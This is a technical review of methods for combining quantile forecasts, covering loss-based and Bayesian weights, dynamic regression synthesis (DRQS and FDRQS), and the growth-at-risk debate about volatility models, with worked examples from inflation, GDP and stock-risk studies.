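Suppose there are K models, all losses lie between 0 and M, and the forecaster uses exponential weights with learning rate η = 1/σ and no forgetting. Let W be the sum over all models of exp(−η × total loss so far). W starts at K and always remains at least as large as the best model's term. Each quarter, log W falls by at least η times the combined forecast's loss, minus η²M²/8. This follows from the convexity of the loss and a standard inequality for bounded variables. Adding up T quarters gives

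regret ≤ (log K)/η + ηTM²/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the weights adapt slowly, and a large η makes the second large because they adjust too sharply. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 log K/T)/M, where regret is at most M√(T log K/2). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the regret per quarter approaches zero for any data.

The guarantee is weak for typical macroeconomic sample sizes. Suppose ten models each forecast the 10% quantile of inflation for 80 quarters, inflation has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and outcomes fall at most three points below the forecasts. The largest loss is then 2.7, and the bound on regret is 0.32 a quarter, almost twice the average loss of a perfect quantile forecast. Actual regret would usually be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst possible sequence of outcomes.

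The learning rate that minimises the bound corresponds to σ = 5.6. The scale that best fits the likelihood in this example is σ = 0.175, about thirty times smaller. With σ = 5.6, a loss gap of 0.9 changes equal weights only to 0.54 and 0.46, whereas σ = 0.175 gives one model more than 99% of the weight. The Bayesian weights respond much more strongly to the gap because they are calculated as if the assumed density were correct.

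Forgetting old losses weakens the guarantee further. Berrisch and Ziel note that exponential discounting discards old losses too fast for the long-run guarantees to hold, although slower discounting can preserve them. The basic guarantee also compares the forecaster with one fixed model, while time-varying weights are meant for situations in which the best model changes.

### Separate weights for each part of the distribution

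Berrisch and Ziel apply this approach at each quantile level separately, so a model can have a large weight in the lower tail and a small one in the upper tail. The best separate weights never give a higher CRPS than the best common weights, because common weights are one of the available choices. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the weights, so Berrisch and Ziel smooth them across neighbouring levels. They also sort the combined quantiles to remove crossing.

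*Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (Wintenberger, 2014) introduced a method that gives each model its own learning rate. The forecaster lowers a model's rate if the gap between its losses and the combination's has been erratic. The method also replaces each model's loss with a linear approximation around the combined forecast, which rewards a model for pulling the combination in the right direction. Suppose the combined 10% quantile is 1.5%, a model forecasts −1%, and inflation turns out to be 0.5%. The model's actual loss is 0.75 lower than the combination's, but under the linear approximation it is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 lower. A model that forecasts poorly on its own can therefore gain weight if its errors offset those of the others.

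With this change, the method competes with the best fixed weighted average of the models as well as the best single model. Its average excess loss over the best weighted average shrinks roughly in proportion to √((log K)/T). Its average excess loss over the best single model shrinks roughly in proportion to (log K)/T, but only if the outcome has a bounded range, which is a restrictive condition.

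Berrisch and Ziel tested the method on daily prices of European carbon emission allowances from 2013 to 2020, with five models and 1,841 forecasts. Smoothed separate weights had a lower CRPS than equal weights (p = 0.04). With common weights, the improvement was about a third smaller (p = 0.15). But they tried many variants, so a few p-values below 0.05 are not surprising.

One of the five models forecast the lower part of the distribution especially well, and the method gave it most of the weight there while keeping the weights in the upper part closer to equal. The combinations did worse than this model in the first year and overtook it only later. A year of daily prices is about 250 observations, and collecting that many quarterly observations would take more than sixty years.

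### Ninety forecasts of stock-market risk

Taylor and Wang tested loss-based weights on a much larger set of models. They forecast the 2.5% quantile of daily returns (value-at-risk) and the expected shortfall beyond it for six stock indices. Each series had 5,400 days and ended in May 2022. The 90 forecasting methods ranged from simple historical quantiles to volatility models that used five-minute trading data. Taylor and Wang estimated the methods on rolling windows of 1,800 days, used the next 1,800 days of forecasts to estimate the first combination weights, and evaluated the combinations on the last 1,800 days.

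Two of their combining methods came from earlier work by Taylor. Relative-score combining gives method m the weight

wₘ ∝ exp(−λ × total past score),

where the score is a joint score for the quantile and the expected shortfall. This is the exponential formula again, with λ as the learning rate. Taylor and Wang choose the λ that gives the combined forecast the best past score, and re-estimate it every day. Minimum-score combining chooses all the weights directly to minimise the combined forecast's past score. It uses one set of weights for the quantile and another for the gap between the quantile and the shortfall, so 90 methods require 178 free weights.

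The table shows the percentage improvement over a historical quantile from the past 250 days, averaged over five scores and six indices. The last two columns show the same comparison with estimation windows of 900 days.

| Combining method | 90 methods, 1,800 days | 6 methods, 1,800 days | 90 methods, 900 days | 6 methods, 900 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best past method only | 13.5 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
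| Equal weights | 14.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Mean after trimming the highest forecasts | 14.3 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| Probability averaging | 14.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| Relative score | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Minimum score | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 17.3 |

Taylor and Wang conclude that relative-score and minimum-score combining are "hard to beat". However, these methods beat equal weights by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points when combining all 90 methods with the longer window, and by about two points when combining six methods with the shorter window. Taylor and Wang selected the six for diversity and expected accuracy, so a less well-chosen small pool might have done worse.

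Trimming and probability averaging did well with the full pool because they give more pessimistic forecasts than equal weights, and the individual methods tended to understate risk. The only combining methods that passed every calibration test for all six indices were probability averaging, minimum-score combining and a close variant of minimum-score combining. A more flexible form of trimming, with two parameters to estimate instead of one, did worse than equal weights.

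The statistical evidence for the ranking is not strong, even with 1,800 days. For the quantile loss, equal weights remained in Taylor and Wang's 75% model confidence set for all six indices.

### From days to quarters

A window of 1,800 days contains about 45 outcomes below a correct 2.5% quantile, but a window of 80 quarters contains only about two. Collecting 1,800 quarterly outcomes would take 450 years. One learning rate can be estimated reasonably well from 45 breaches but hardly from two, and two are far too few to estimate 178 weights.

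The shorter window offers some guidance for small samples, although even 900 days contain more than twenty expected breaches. With this smaller amount of data and 27 methods, relative-score combining, which has a single parameter, improved on the historical quantile by 16.7%, compared with 16.2% for minimum-score combining.

Daily returns also suit these methods because volatility rises and falls in persistent waves, so a model that tracks it well can quickly build up a record of smaller losses. The loss from a one-day forecast is known the next day, but the loss from a forecast of inflation twelve quarters ahead is known only three years later, so the weights always reflect how the models performed in an earlier economy. Stock prices are also not revised, whereas a revision to GDP can change which model had the smaller loss.

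### Bayesian weights or loss-based weights

The main argument for Bayesian weights is coherence. If the likelihood is right, Bayes' rule uses all the information in the data, and one calculation gives the coefficients, the weights and the uncertainty about both. This argument is much weaker for quantile regressions, because the likelihood is wrong and the forgetting step is an approximation.

Bayesian weights also account for uncertainty about the coefficients. In the method of Bernardi and colleagues, a model with poorly estimated coefficients has a wider predictive density. This rightly lowers its weight after ordinary outcomes, but it raises its weight after an extreme outcome, even if its quantile forecast was no better than the other models'. The combined quantile uses only the average coefficients, so the uncertainty affects the forecast only through the weights.

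Loss-based weights avoid the false likelihood and use the same loss by which the forecaster will be judged. They work with any forecast, including survey and committee forecasts that have no likelihood. Past losses also include the loss caused by badly estimated coefficients, provided the forecaster made the forecasts without later data. However, this loss appears only after the model has made bad forecasts, and in the tails it may take years to show.

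The loss-based approach, with a learning rate well below the one implied by the likelihood, seems easier to defend when a forecaster needs a single tail quantile. The Bayesian approach is more attractive when the component models forecast whole densities that the forecaster finds believable. A forecaster can also combine the two by estimating each quantile regression with Bayesian methods and then weighting the forecasts by their past losses.

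## Combining quantile forecasts by dynamic regression

A forecaster can also estimate the weights by regressing the outcome on the models' quantile forecasts. The weights are then coefficients that may be negative and need not add up to one, and the regression can have an intercept. In *Combining forecast quantiles using quantile regression* (1998), Taylor and Bunn proposed a version with fixed coefficients and warned against leaving out the intercept. Minimising the quantile loss moves the intercept until a share τ of past outcomes lies below the combined forecast. Without an intercept, this coverage is not guaranteed, even in the estimation sample.

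Even if each quantile forecast is correct, combining them may require an intercept or weights that don't add up to one. In the earlier example, growth is the sum of three shocks. Each of the two forecasters sees a different shock and correctly puts the 5% quantile 2.33 below it. Growth falls below the average of the two forecasts only 2.9% of the time, rather than 5%.

The best forecast given both shocks is their sum minus 1.64. A regression can reproduce it exactly by giving each forecast a weight of 1 and adding an intercept of 3.01. The expected quantile loss is 0.130 for the plain average, 0.126 for the average with an intercept, and 0.103 with free weights. Most of the gain here comes from letting the weights add up to 2.

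### Forecasts as uncertain predictors

McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, let such weights change over time. Their approach, Bayesian predictive synthesis, treats the models' forecasts as data that a decision maker uses to form her own forecast. If hₙ is model n's forecast density, her forecast density for the outcome y is

p(y) = ∫ s(y | x₁, …, x_N) h₁(x₁) ⋯ h_N(x_N) dx₁ ⋯ dx_N.

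The synthesis function s is the distribution the decision maker would assign to y if model 1 had predicted exactly x₁, model 2 exactly x₂, and so on. The models supply densities, so she draws one value from each, applies s to the draws, and averages the results over many draws. If s picks one of the drawn values with fixed probabilities, the result is a linear pool, of which Bayesian model averaging is a special case.

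The theory leaves the choice of s open. McAlinn and West use a regression with drifting coefficients,

yₜ = θ₀ₜ + θ₁ₜx₁ₜ + … + θ_Nₜx_Nₜ + νₜ,

in which the intercept and the weights follow random walks and νₜ is normal. One discount factor sets how fast the weights drift, and another sets how fast the variance of νₜ changes.

They tested the method on forecasts of US inflation from 1990 to 2014, using four small models with different lags of inflation, interest rates and unemployment. They included equal weights in the comparison.

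| Forecast | Mean squared error, 1 quarter ahead | Mean squared error, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive synthesis | 0.051 | 0.369 |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 0.058 | 0.428 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.062 | 0.488 |
| Best single model | 0.060 | 0.416 |

Synthesis had a mean squared error 11% lower than equal weights one quarter ahead and 14% lower four quarters ahead. Bayesian model averaging had put nearly all its weight on one model before the test began. The regression gave the most weight to a different model and cut the first model's weight during the financial crisis.

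The four-quarter result depends on fitting the regression to forecasts made four quarters earlier. When McAlinn and West instead projected the one-quarter regression forward, its total log score over the 100 quarters was 85 points below that of the equal-weight pool. The regression fitted to the four-quarter horizon scored 80 points above the pool.

These results are encouraging, but McAlinn and West report no significance tests. They say they tried a range of priors and discount factors and kept values that forecast well, although nearby values led to the same conclusions. Their study covers means and densities, and they leave forecasts supplied only as quantiles for future work.

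### The quantile version

Kobayashi and colleagues took up that case in March 2026 with dynamic regression quantile synthesis (DRQS). They replace the normal error with an asymmetric Laplace error, so that the regression predicts a quantile:

yₜ = θ₀ₜ + θ₁ₜf₁ₜ + … + θ_Nₜf_Nₜ + εₜ.

Here fₙₜ is model n's forecast of the quantile at level τ, and the combined forecast is the right-hand side of the equation without εₜ. The forecaster estimates a separate regression at each quantile level. Each regression is in effect the dynamic quantile linear model of Gonçalves and colleagues, with other models' forecasts in place of economic predictors.

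Each fₙₜ is uncertain because the component model estimates its quantile. DRQS therefore gives it a normal distribution, with the mean and variance from the component model's posterior. To estimate the weights, the forecaster uses the same kind of Gibbs sampler as for other drifting quantile regressions, but also lets the error scale drift and adds a step to each round to draw the component forecasts. Each draw balances the model's forecast against the value that would best explain the outcome, and stays closer to the forecast when that forecast's variance is smaller.

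Kobayashi and colleagues run 4,000 rounds and discard the first 1,000. They repeat this for every new quarter at each of 19 quantile levels.

The uncertainty about a model's forecasts affects the combined forecast only indirectly, through the past forecasts that helped to determine the weights. The point forecast for next quarter is the average of the simulated quantiles. Because the draws of next quarter's fₙ are independent of the weights, this equals the average intercept plus the sum of the models' central forecasts, each multiplied by its average weight. The uncertainty also smooths the kink in the asymmetric Laplace density, so the likelihood no longer exactly matches the quantile loss and the intercept ensures the right coverage only approximately.

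The weights start at one quarter each for four models, with a wide prior on the intercept. This prior soon stops mattering because the discount factors are low. For inflation, Kobayashi and colleagues set both discount factors to 0.90, which gives an effective memory of ten quarters. At the 10% quantile, one breach is expected in ten quarters, and the regression has to estimate an intercept and four weights from it. For growth they use 0.85, which shortens the memory to less than seven quarters. McAlinn and West recommend values between 0.90 and 0.99 and warn that lower ones make the weights too reactive, especially at longer horizons.

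Separate regressions with unrestricted weights can also produce quantile crossing, so Kobayashi and colleagues sort the quantiles before turning them into densities. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) instead treats an expert's five quantile forecasts as five separate inputs to a mixture, with a prior that gives each one more influence near the corresponding quantile of the outcome. The result is a single distribution, so its quantiles cannot cross.

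### What a negative weight means

A weight in DRQS measures neither a model's probability nor its quality. A reasonably accurate model can have a negative best weight if its errors closely resemble those of a better model. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) states that, for two unbiased forecasts of the mean, the worse model's best weight is negative when the correlation between the errors exceeds the ratio of the better model's error standard deviation to the worse model's.

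Suppose two models' forecast errors have standard deviations of 0.9 and 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The best weights are then 1.45 on the better model and −0.45 on the worse one. When the worse model's forecast is higher, part of the gap reflects an error that the better model also makes to a lesser degree, and the negative weight corrects for it.

In this example, the combination lowers the error standard deviation only from 0.90 to 0.89, and the best weights are sensitive to the correlation between the two models' errors. If that correlation is 0.85 instead of 0.95, the worse model's best weight changes from −0.45 to 0.16. A few years of quarterly data are not enough to estimate the correlation between tail errors that precisely.

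Errors in the weights have little effect when the models' forecasts are close. If two forecasts are 0.2 points apart and their weights add up to one, an error of 0.5 in the weights moves the combined forecast by 0.1 points. If the forecasts are 6 points apart, the same error moves it by 3 points. Negative weights can also take the combined forecast outside the range of the models' forecasts. With weights of 1.45 and −0.45 and crisis forecasts of −10% and −4%, the combined forecast is −12.7%. This forecast may be accurate, but the guarantee about the average loss no longer holds.

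McAlinn and West defend unrestricted weights with the case in which all models overestimate the outcome. A weighted average cannot then fall below the lowest forecast, but an unrestricted regression can. This is a good argument for an intercept, which would remove a constant bias even if the weights had to be positive and add up to one. The case for unrestricted weights depends on situations like the three shocks, where each model contains information that the others lack, but models fitted to nearly the same data seldom differ that much.

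### US inflation from 2014 to 2019

Kobayashi and colleagues first applied DRQS to US consumer price inflation, combining four dynamic quantile linear models. The first uses only last quarter's inflation. The second adds long-run inflation expectations, the third adds unemployment and import prices, and the fourth adds second lags of inflation and expectations. They fitted the component models to data starting in 1983 and used those models' forecasts from 1998 onward to estimate the combination. They scored forecasts for the 23 quarters from the second quarter of 2014 to the end of 2019.

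They graph each model's cumulative CRPS relative to that of the first model. For quarterly inflation, DRQS had the lowest score for most of the period, both unweighted and with extra weight on the upper tail. With extra weight on the lower tail, the fourth model had the lowest score at first, but by the end DRQS and all the models except the first had about the same score. For inflation over four quarters, DRQS had the lowest score in the second half of the period under all three weightings.

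The estimated weights were positive for the second and fourth models in most quarters, and negative or close to zero for the first and third. Each model contains all the predictors of the one before it, so their errors are probably highly correlated, which tends to produce negative weights. For four-quarter inflation, the fourth and largest model had the dominant weight, and on its own it gave quantile forecasts similar to those of DRQS.

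Inflation was low and steady in these years, so the test includes neither a collapse in prices nor the surge of 2021 to 2023. A method meant to adapt quickly should have its best chance of success during the surge, but the data end too early to test this.

### Sharing weights across countries

Growth in 18 countries gives the forecaster more tail outcomes to work with, but separate regressions do not pool them. With four component models and an intercept, 18 countries also require 90 drifting coefficients at each quantile level. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore propose a factor version, FDRQS, in which the countries' weights move together. Country i's weight on model n is

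θᵢₙₜ = λᵢₙ₁uₙ₁ₜ + … + λᵢₙ₅uₙ₅ₜ.

All countries share the five factors u, which drift over time, but each country has its own loadings λ, which stay fixed over the sample. Suppose the weight on one model depends on a single factor, with a loading of 1 for the United States and 0.5 for Japan. If the factor rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the American weight on that model rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the Japanese weight from 0.2 to 0.3.

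This reduces the number of drifting quantities from 90 to 25, although the forecaster must also estimate 450 fixed loadings. A shrinkage prior pulls the loadings towards zero, more strongly for each successive factor, so unneeded factors have little effect. It also centres the weights on zero, where the component models would have no influence on the forecast, whereas the prior in single-country DRQS centres them on equal weights.

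With a discount factor of 0.85, the expected number of breaches of the 5% quantile within the effective memory is about a third for one country and six for 18 countries. Those six breaches carry less information than six independent ones would, because recessions often hit many countries at once.

An earlier extension to several series, *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues, 2017), gives each series its own weights and lets the regression errors be correlated across series. In FDRQS, by contrast, the errors are independent across countries, and the weights capture the information the countries share.

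### Growth from 2010 to 2023

The growth test combines three dynamic quantile linear models for each country with a nonlinear model that covers all the countries. Forecasts are evaluated from the first quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2023. The nonlinear model adds up many small decision trees, each of which splits the data by conditions such as whether interest rates were above a certain level. This model is also the benchmark, and the scores reported here are total CRPS divided by its total CRPS, so values below one are improvements.

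| Method | Quarterly growth, all countries | Four-quarter growth, all countries | Quarterly growth, US | Quarterly growth, New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDRQS | 0.925 | 0.757 | 0.999 | 1.068 |
| DRQS, each country separately | 1.030 | 0.897 | 1.156 | 1.119 |
| Quantile model 1 (one lag of growth) | 1.034 | 0.796 | 1.230 | 1.197 |
| Quantile model 2 (two lags of growth) | 1.077 | 0.870 | 1.333 | 1.256 |
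| Quantile model 3 (extra lags of inflation and interest rates) | 1.034 | 0.798 | 1.205 | 1.177 |

FDRQS had the lowest total score for both measures of growth. For quarterly growth it beat every other method in 15 of the 18 countries, though its advantage over the benchmark in the United States was only 0.1%. In New Zealand it was 7% worse than the benchmark, and in Korea and Norway at least one of the simple quantile models did better. For four-quarter growth it was the best method in 13 countries and tied in the United Kingdom.

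The 24% improvement for four-quarter growth is due more to the benchmark's badly calibrated forecast distributions than to the combination. All the other methods also beat the benchmark on this measure. Compared with the first quantile model, FDRQS lowered the score by 5%.

The benchmark is also a reduced version of the model developed for 11 advanced economies in *Investigating Growth at Risk Using a Multi-country Non-parametric Quantile Factor Model* (Clark, Huber and colleagues, 2021). The original combines a linear part with the trees, in proportions estimated from the data. The estimated weight on the trees was usually close to one in the tails and close to zero in the centre of the distribution. A prior on the linear part also pulls the countries' coefficients towards a common mean. Clark and colleagues found that both features often helped. The version in the growth test has neither,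 because it omits the linear part.

Much of the ranking was due to the pandemic. Before 2020, single-country DRQS usually had the second-lowest total score, and for four-quarter growth it was roughly level with FDRQS and the quantile models in most countries. All the methods forecast badly in 2020, but DRQS deteriorated so much that it fell behind some of its components. By the end of the sample, its relative score for quarterly growth was 1.39 in Canada and 1.50 in Peru, compared with 0.99 and 0.98 for FDRQS.

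A likely reason is that in 2020 the outcomes were huge, the component forecasts were far apart, and the weights had a memory of under seven quarters. The factor version limits how far one country's weights can move on their own. Kobayashi and colleagues report that its weights shifted towards the tree model after 2020 at the 90% quantile in Japan and the United States. However, they estimated those weights from the full sample, so the weights shown for 2020 also reflect data up to 2023 and differ from those a forecaster would have used at the time.

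### Pooling or changing weights

Single-country DRQS directly tests changing regression weights, and it performed poorly. For quarterly growth, it beat all four of its components only in South Africa. For four-quarter growth, its total score was 13% higher (worse) than the first quantile model's. FDRQS, the factor version, scored 10% lower than DRQS for quarterly growth and 16% lower for four-quarter growth. The gains seem to come mainly from what FDRQS adds.

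However, it adds both information from other countries and shrinkage. A DRQS regression with weights pulled towards equality might have avoided the worst errors of 2020 without any foreign data. The pooled regression might also have done as well with constant weights. Kobayashi and colleagues report results for neither variant, nor for other discount factors. Clark and colleagues provide separate evidence for pooling. Their prior that pulls countries together typically improved the forecasts, and once they used it, adding foreign predictors brought little further benefit.

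Neither application includes a simple average. This is a serious omission because, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out, simple averages are a sensible choice when data are scarce, and structural change tends to hurt elaborate weighting schemes more. The published scores nevertheless allow a partial comparison. Since the loss of an averaged quantile never exceeds the average of the models' losses, an equal-weight average of the four components must have a total score no higher than the average of their four scores:

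(1 + 0.796 + 0.870 + 0.798)/4 = 0.866

for four-quarter growth. Single-country DRQS scored 0.897, so equal weights would certainly have beaten it. For quarterly growth the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.036, which is too close to the DRQS score of 1.030 to establish which was better. FDRQS is below both limits, but a simple average could be as well.

A simple average is also the natural benchmark because FDRQS often behaves like one. In the four countries whose forecasts Kobayashi and colleagues plot, its quantiles generally lie between those of the first quantile model and the tree model, even though its weights allow them to fall outside that range.

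Kobayashi and colleagues also do not compare their method with the dynamic model averaging of Bernardi and colleagues, which they criticise as cumbersome to implement and tune. They do not test whether any difference in scores is statistically significant. There are 990 forecasts for each measure of growth across the 18 countries, but these cover only 55 quarters, and the pandemic hit all the countries together. The total score adds up the countries' losses in percentage points of growth, so the countries whose growth swings most count the most.

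Kobayashi and colleagues combine the PITs of all countries and quarters in one graph, where FDRQS, DRQS and the first quantile model all look well calibrated, so the calibration evidence does not favor any of these methods. Pooling can hide errors, since forecasts that are too optimistic in one country may offset forecasts that are too pessimistic in another. Kobayashi and colleagues do not report coverage at the 5% or 10% quantile separately.

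### What a forecaster would have known

As the equations are written, the growth models predict a quarter's GDP from inflation, share prices, exchange rates and interest rates in the same quarter. A forecaster at the end of March would not have known the second-quarter values, but would have had most of them by July, shortly before the first estimate of second-quarter GDP. The exercise therefore resembles estimating growth in a quarter that has just ended. The date subscripts may be a mistake, since the inflation models use only earlier values. If the subscripts are correct, the scores overstate how well any of the methods would have forecast a quarter ahead. The ranking of the methods is less affected because all the growth models have the same advantage.

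The results for four-quarter growth are for forecasts one quarter ahead, not four. The outcome is growth over the four quarters ending in the quarter being forecast, and the lagged predictors come from one or two quarters earlier, so three of the four quarters are already known. The component models use this information poorly because they include past four-quarter growth rates but not growth in the individual quarter that is about to drop out. For example, US output fell by more than 8% in the second quarter of 2020, and a year later a forecaster could calculate that four-quarter growth would jump when that quarter left the window. Adding growth in the three known quarters to a forecast of the fourth would be a simple and probably strong competitor.

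The data come from a single compilation, Mohaddes and Raissi's (2024) *Compilation, Revision and Updating of the Global VAR (GVAR) Database, 1979Q2-2023Q3*. It uses figures available at the end of 2023, so the GDP series include revisions that forecasters in 2010 or 2020 did not have. Mohaddes and Raissi extrapolated India's GDP before the second quarter of 1996 from industrial production. The component models' first estimation sample ends in 1994, so it contains no measured quarterly GDP for India. The documentation lists sources for long-term interest rates in only 11 of the 18 countries, although the published equations include this predictor for every country.

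## Output shortfalls and the challenge from volatility models

Combining forecasts of the lower tail of output growth is useful only if models can predict how that tail moves. The best-known evidence that they can is in *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019), which found that the lower quantiles of US growth fall when financial conditions tighten, while the upper quantiles change little. Critics have since argued that little beyond the mean of growth is predictable, or that ordinary volatility models forecast the tail just as well.

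### The growth-at-risk regression

In the working-paper version, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016) used quarterly US data from 1973 to 2015 and the quantile regression

Q(τ) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)gₜ + β₂(τ)fₜ.

The outcome is average growth over the next one or four quarters, gₜ is growth in the current quarter, and fₜ is the Chicago Fed's financial conditions index. The index is a weighted average of 105 measures of money, debt and equity markets and the banking system. A positive value means conditions are tighter than average.

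The slope on the financial conditions index varied greatly across quantiles, and in both tails it differed from the ordinary regression slope at the 10% significance level. Adding current growth to the regression hardly changed the slope on the index. The slope on current growth was about the same at every quantile, so a weak quarter shifts the whole forecast distribution down, while tight financial conditions mostly stretch its lower half. The forecast mean and volatility moved in opposite directions. In forecasts one quarter ahead, a rise of one standard deviation in volatility went with a fall of 0.8 standard deviations in the mean.

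Adrian and colleagues then repeated the exercise out of sample, though with revised data. They estimated the model up to the end of 1992, forecast one and four quarters ahead, then added a quarter of data and repeated the process. The resulting quantiles were almost identical to the full-sample ones, even around 2008, when the estimation sample contained no comparable crisis. The forecast density at the actual outcome was often higher, and rarely lower, than that from a regression on current growth alone. The PITs were consistent with good calibration in the lower quantiles but not in the centre.

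This is good evidence that the estimates are stable, but weaker evidence of tail accuracy, because the density score covers the whole distribution and the paper gives no quantile losses. As Plagborg-Møller (2019) pointed out in a conference *Discussion*, the density gains came from greater precision in normal times, not in bad times. A forecaster who knows that the next quarter will be calm can issue a narrow distribution and score well without any early warning of a recession.

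### How symmetric errors produce a moving lower tail

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the quantile at level τ is μ + zσ, where z is −1.64 at the 5% level and 1.64 at the 95% level. In *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022) use this to explain the growth-at-risk pattern. For example, a growth forecast might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a calm quarter, and a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2 at the start of a recession. The 5% quantile would then fall from −1.64 to −5.29, while the 95% quantile would fall only from 1.64 to 1.29.

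The lower mean reduces both quantiles by two points. The wider spread moves each a further 1.64 points away from the mean, so the lower quantile falls by 3.64 points in total and the upper by only 0.36, even though neither distribution is skewed.

A quantile regression cannot tell this apart from skewness by its slopes alone. Let the mean be a + bf and the standard deviation c + df, where f is the financial conditions index. The quantile is then

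Q(τ) = (a + zc) + (b + zd)f,

which is linear in f with a different slope at each level. With b = −1 and d = 0.6, the slope is −1.99 at the 5% quantile, −1 at the median and −0.01 at the 95% quantile. An economist who ran the growth-at-risk regression on such data would find a sensitive lower tail and a motionless upper one, although the errors are perfectly normal.

Growth over the whole period would also look skewed. If nine in ten quarters came from the calm distribution above and one in ten from the recession distribution, its skewness would be about −1.

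Adrian and colleagues had fitted a model of this kind, with normal errors and a mean and log variance that both depended on growth and financial conditions. It reproduced their main result, but its out-of-sample density scores were somewhat lower than those of the quantile regressions.

The explanation matters for forecasting because volatility models use the data differently from quantile models. If growth is normal with a constant mean and variance, a forecaster can estimate the 5% quantile from the sample mean and standard deviation, to which every quarter contributes. Estimating the quantile directly takes about 1.9 times as many observations for the same precision, and 3.8 times as many at the 1% level. If the errors are not normal, the estimate based on the mean and standard deviation is biased, so the choice of method depends on whether that bias is smaller than the noise added by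 direct estimation.

### GARCH forecasts across 24 countries

GARCH, the standard volatility model in finance, forecasts the variance from the latest forecast error e and the latest variance:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + aeₜ² + bσ²ₜ.

For output, the forecaster adds an autoregression for the mean. Suppose growth averages 2.5%, the coefficient on last quarter's growth is 0.4, and ω, a and b are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The variance then averages 5, and when the forecast mean and variance are at their averages, the 5% and 95% quantiles are −1.2% and 6.2%.

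If growth comes in at −3.5%, six points below the forecast, the mean falls to 0.1% and the variance rises to 14.3, so the quantiles become −6.1% and 6.3%. The lower quantile drops by five points and the upper one barely moves, even though the model uses no financial data. A six-point surprise in the other direction would have left the lower quantile near −1.3% and raised the upper one to 11.1%. The model therefore produces the growth-at-risk pattern only when most large surprises are negative.

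Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared out-of-sample forecasts from such models for 24 OECD countries with forecasts from quantile regressions that used several proposed measures of downside risk, including national financial conditions indices, as predictors. The two approaches performed similarly, though GARCH(1,1), the version above, was if anything more accurate. Adrian and colleagues had found that GARCH terms added no explanatory power to their mean-and-variance model for the United States once it included growth and financial conditions. Both findings can hold, because a predictor can make GARCH terms redundant in a model fitted to past data without improving forecasts. The 24-country result is more relevant to forecasters.

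### Vector autoregressions with changing volatility

Carriero and colleagues tested a richer volatility model on US data. The model is a vector autoregression with four lags of growth, unemployment, inflation, the federal funds rate and the financial conditions index, and its coefficients have a Minnesota prior. It has stochastic volatility, meaning that the log variance of each error follows its own autoregression with random shocks. Quantile forecasts come from simulating the model many times. The 5% quantile, for example, is the value below which 5% of the simulated outcomes lie.

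One quarter ahead, this model's forecast distributions are symmetric by construction, apart from the effects of parameter uncertainty. In a second version, one common volatility factor enters the equations for the means, so a jump in uncertainty can lower growth and widen the distribution in the same quarter. This version's forecasts can be skewed, but a test at the 5% level rejected symmetry for its one-quarter growth forecasts only 7% of the time, about as often as it would by chance, and 19% of the time four quarters ahead.

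They forecast from 1985 onward with the GDP, price and unemployment figures available at the time. They used the revised financial conditions index, but cite Amburgey and McCracken, who rebuilt the index's real-time history from 1988 and got comparable results. The table divides the volatility model's quantile losses for growth by those of the growth-at-risk regression, so values below one mean the volatility model was more accurate.

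| Forecast | Basic model, 1985–2019 | Common-factor version, 1985–2019 | Basic model, 1985–2021 | Common-factor version, 1985–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile, 1 quarter ahead | 1.135 | 1.006 | 0.941 | 0.918 |
| 5% quantile, 4 quarters | 1.016 | 1.111 | 0.927 | 0.964 |
| 95% quantile, 1 quarter | 0.913 | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.638 |
| 95% quantile, 4 quarters | 0.877 | 0.833 | 0.603 | 0.660 |

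At the 5% quantile, the quantile regression did slightly better than the volatility models up to 2019 and the pandemic reversed the order, but none of the differences is statistically significant. At the 95% quantile, the volatility models were clearly more accurate, with gains of 9% to 17% before the pandemic that are significant at the 5% level or better. The upper tail is rarely the focus of growth-at-risk studies, but this is a real weakness of the quantile regression.

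The asymmetry that started the debate also shrank out of sample. Carriero and colleagues measured how much the average outcome in the worst 5% of each forecast distribution varied over time, relative to the average in the best 5%. In four-quarter-ahead quantile regressions estimated on the full sample, the lower tail varied 1.7 times as much as the upper tail. Out of sample, the ratio was 1.4 four quarters ahead and 0.8 one quarter ahead, so at the shorter horizon the upper tail varied more.

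They also replaced the financial conditions index with a measure of financial market turbulence, and the vector autoregressions then forecast tail risks better than the quantile regression. So the quantile regression nearly matches them in the table partly because the index was well chosen. The published version, *Capturing Macro‐Economic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2024), has the same main conclusion, that the volatility models capture tail risks.

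### What happened in 2020

In the longer sample, the pandemic years 2020 and 2021 account for about two thirds of the quantile regression's total loss since 1985 for one-quarter-ahead forecasts at the 5% level, as calculated from the published averages.

For the second quarter of 2020, the quantile regression's 5% quantile of growth was −4.0 and the basic volatility model's was −3.9. Actual growth was −37.4, measured as 400 times the log change (an annual rate of about −31%). Neither model predicted the collapse, but their forecasts for the third quarter differed. The quantile regression's 5% and 95% quantiles were −26 and −12, implying almost no chance of a recovery, while the volatility model's were −23 and 19. Growth was 29, above both ranges but much further above the quantile regression's.

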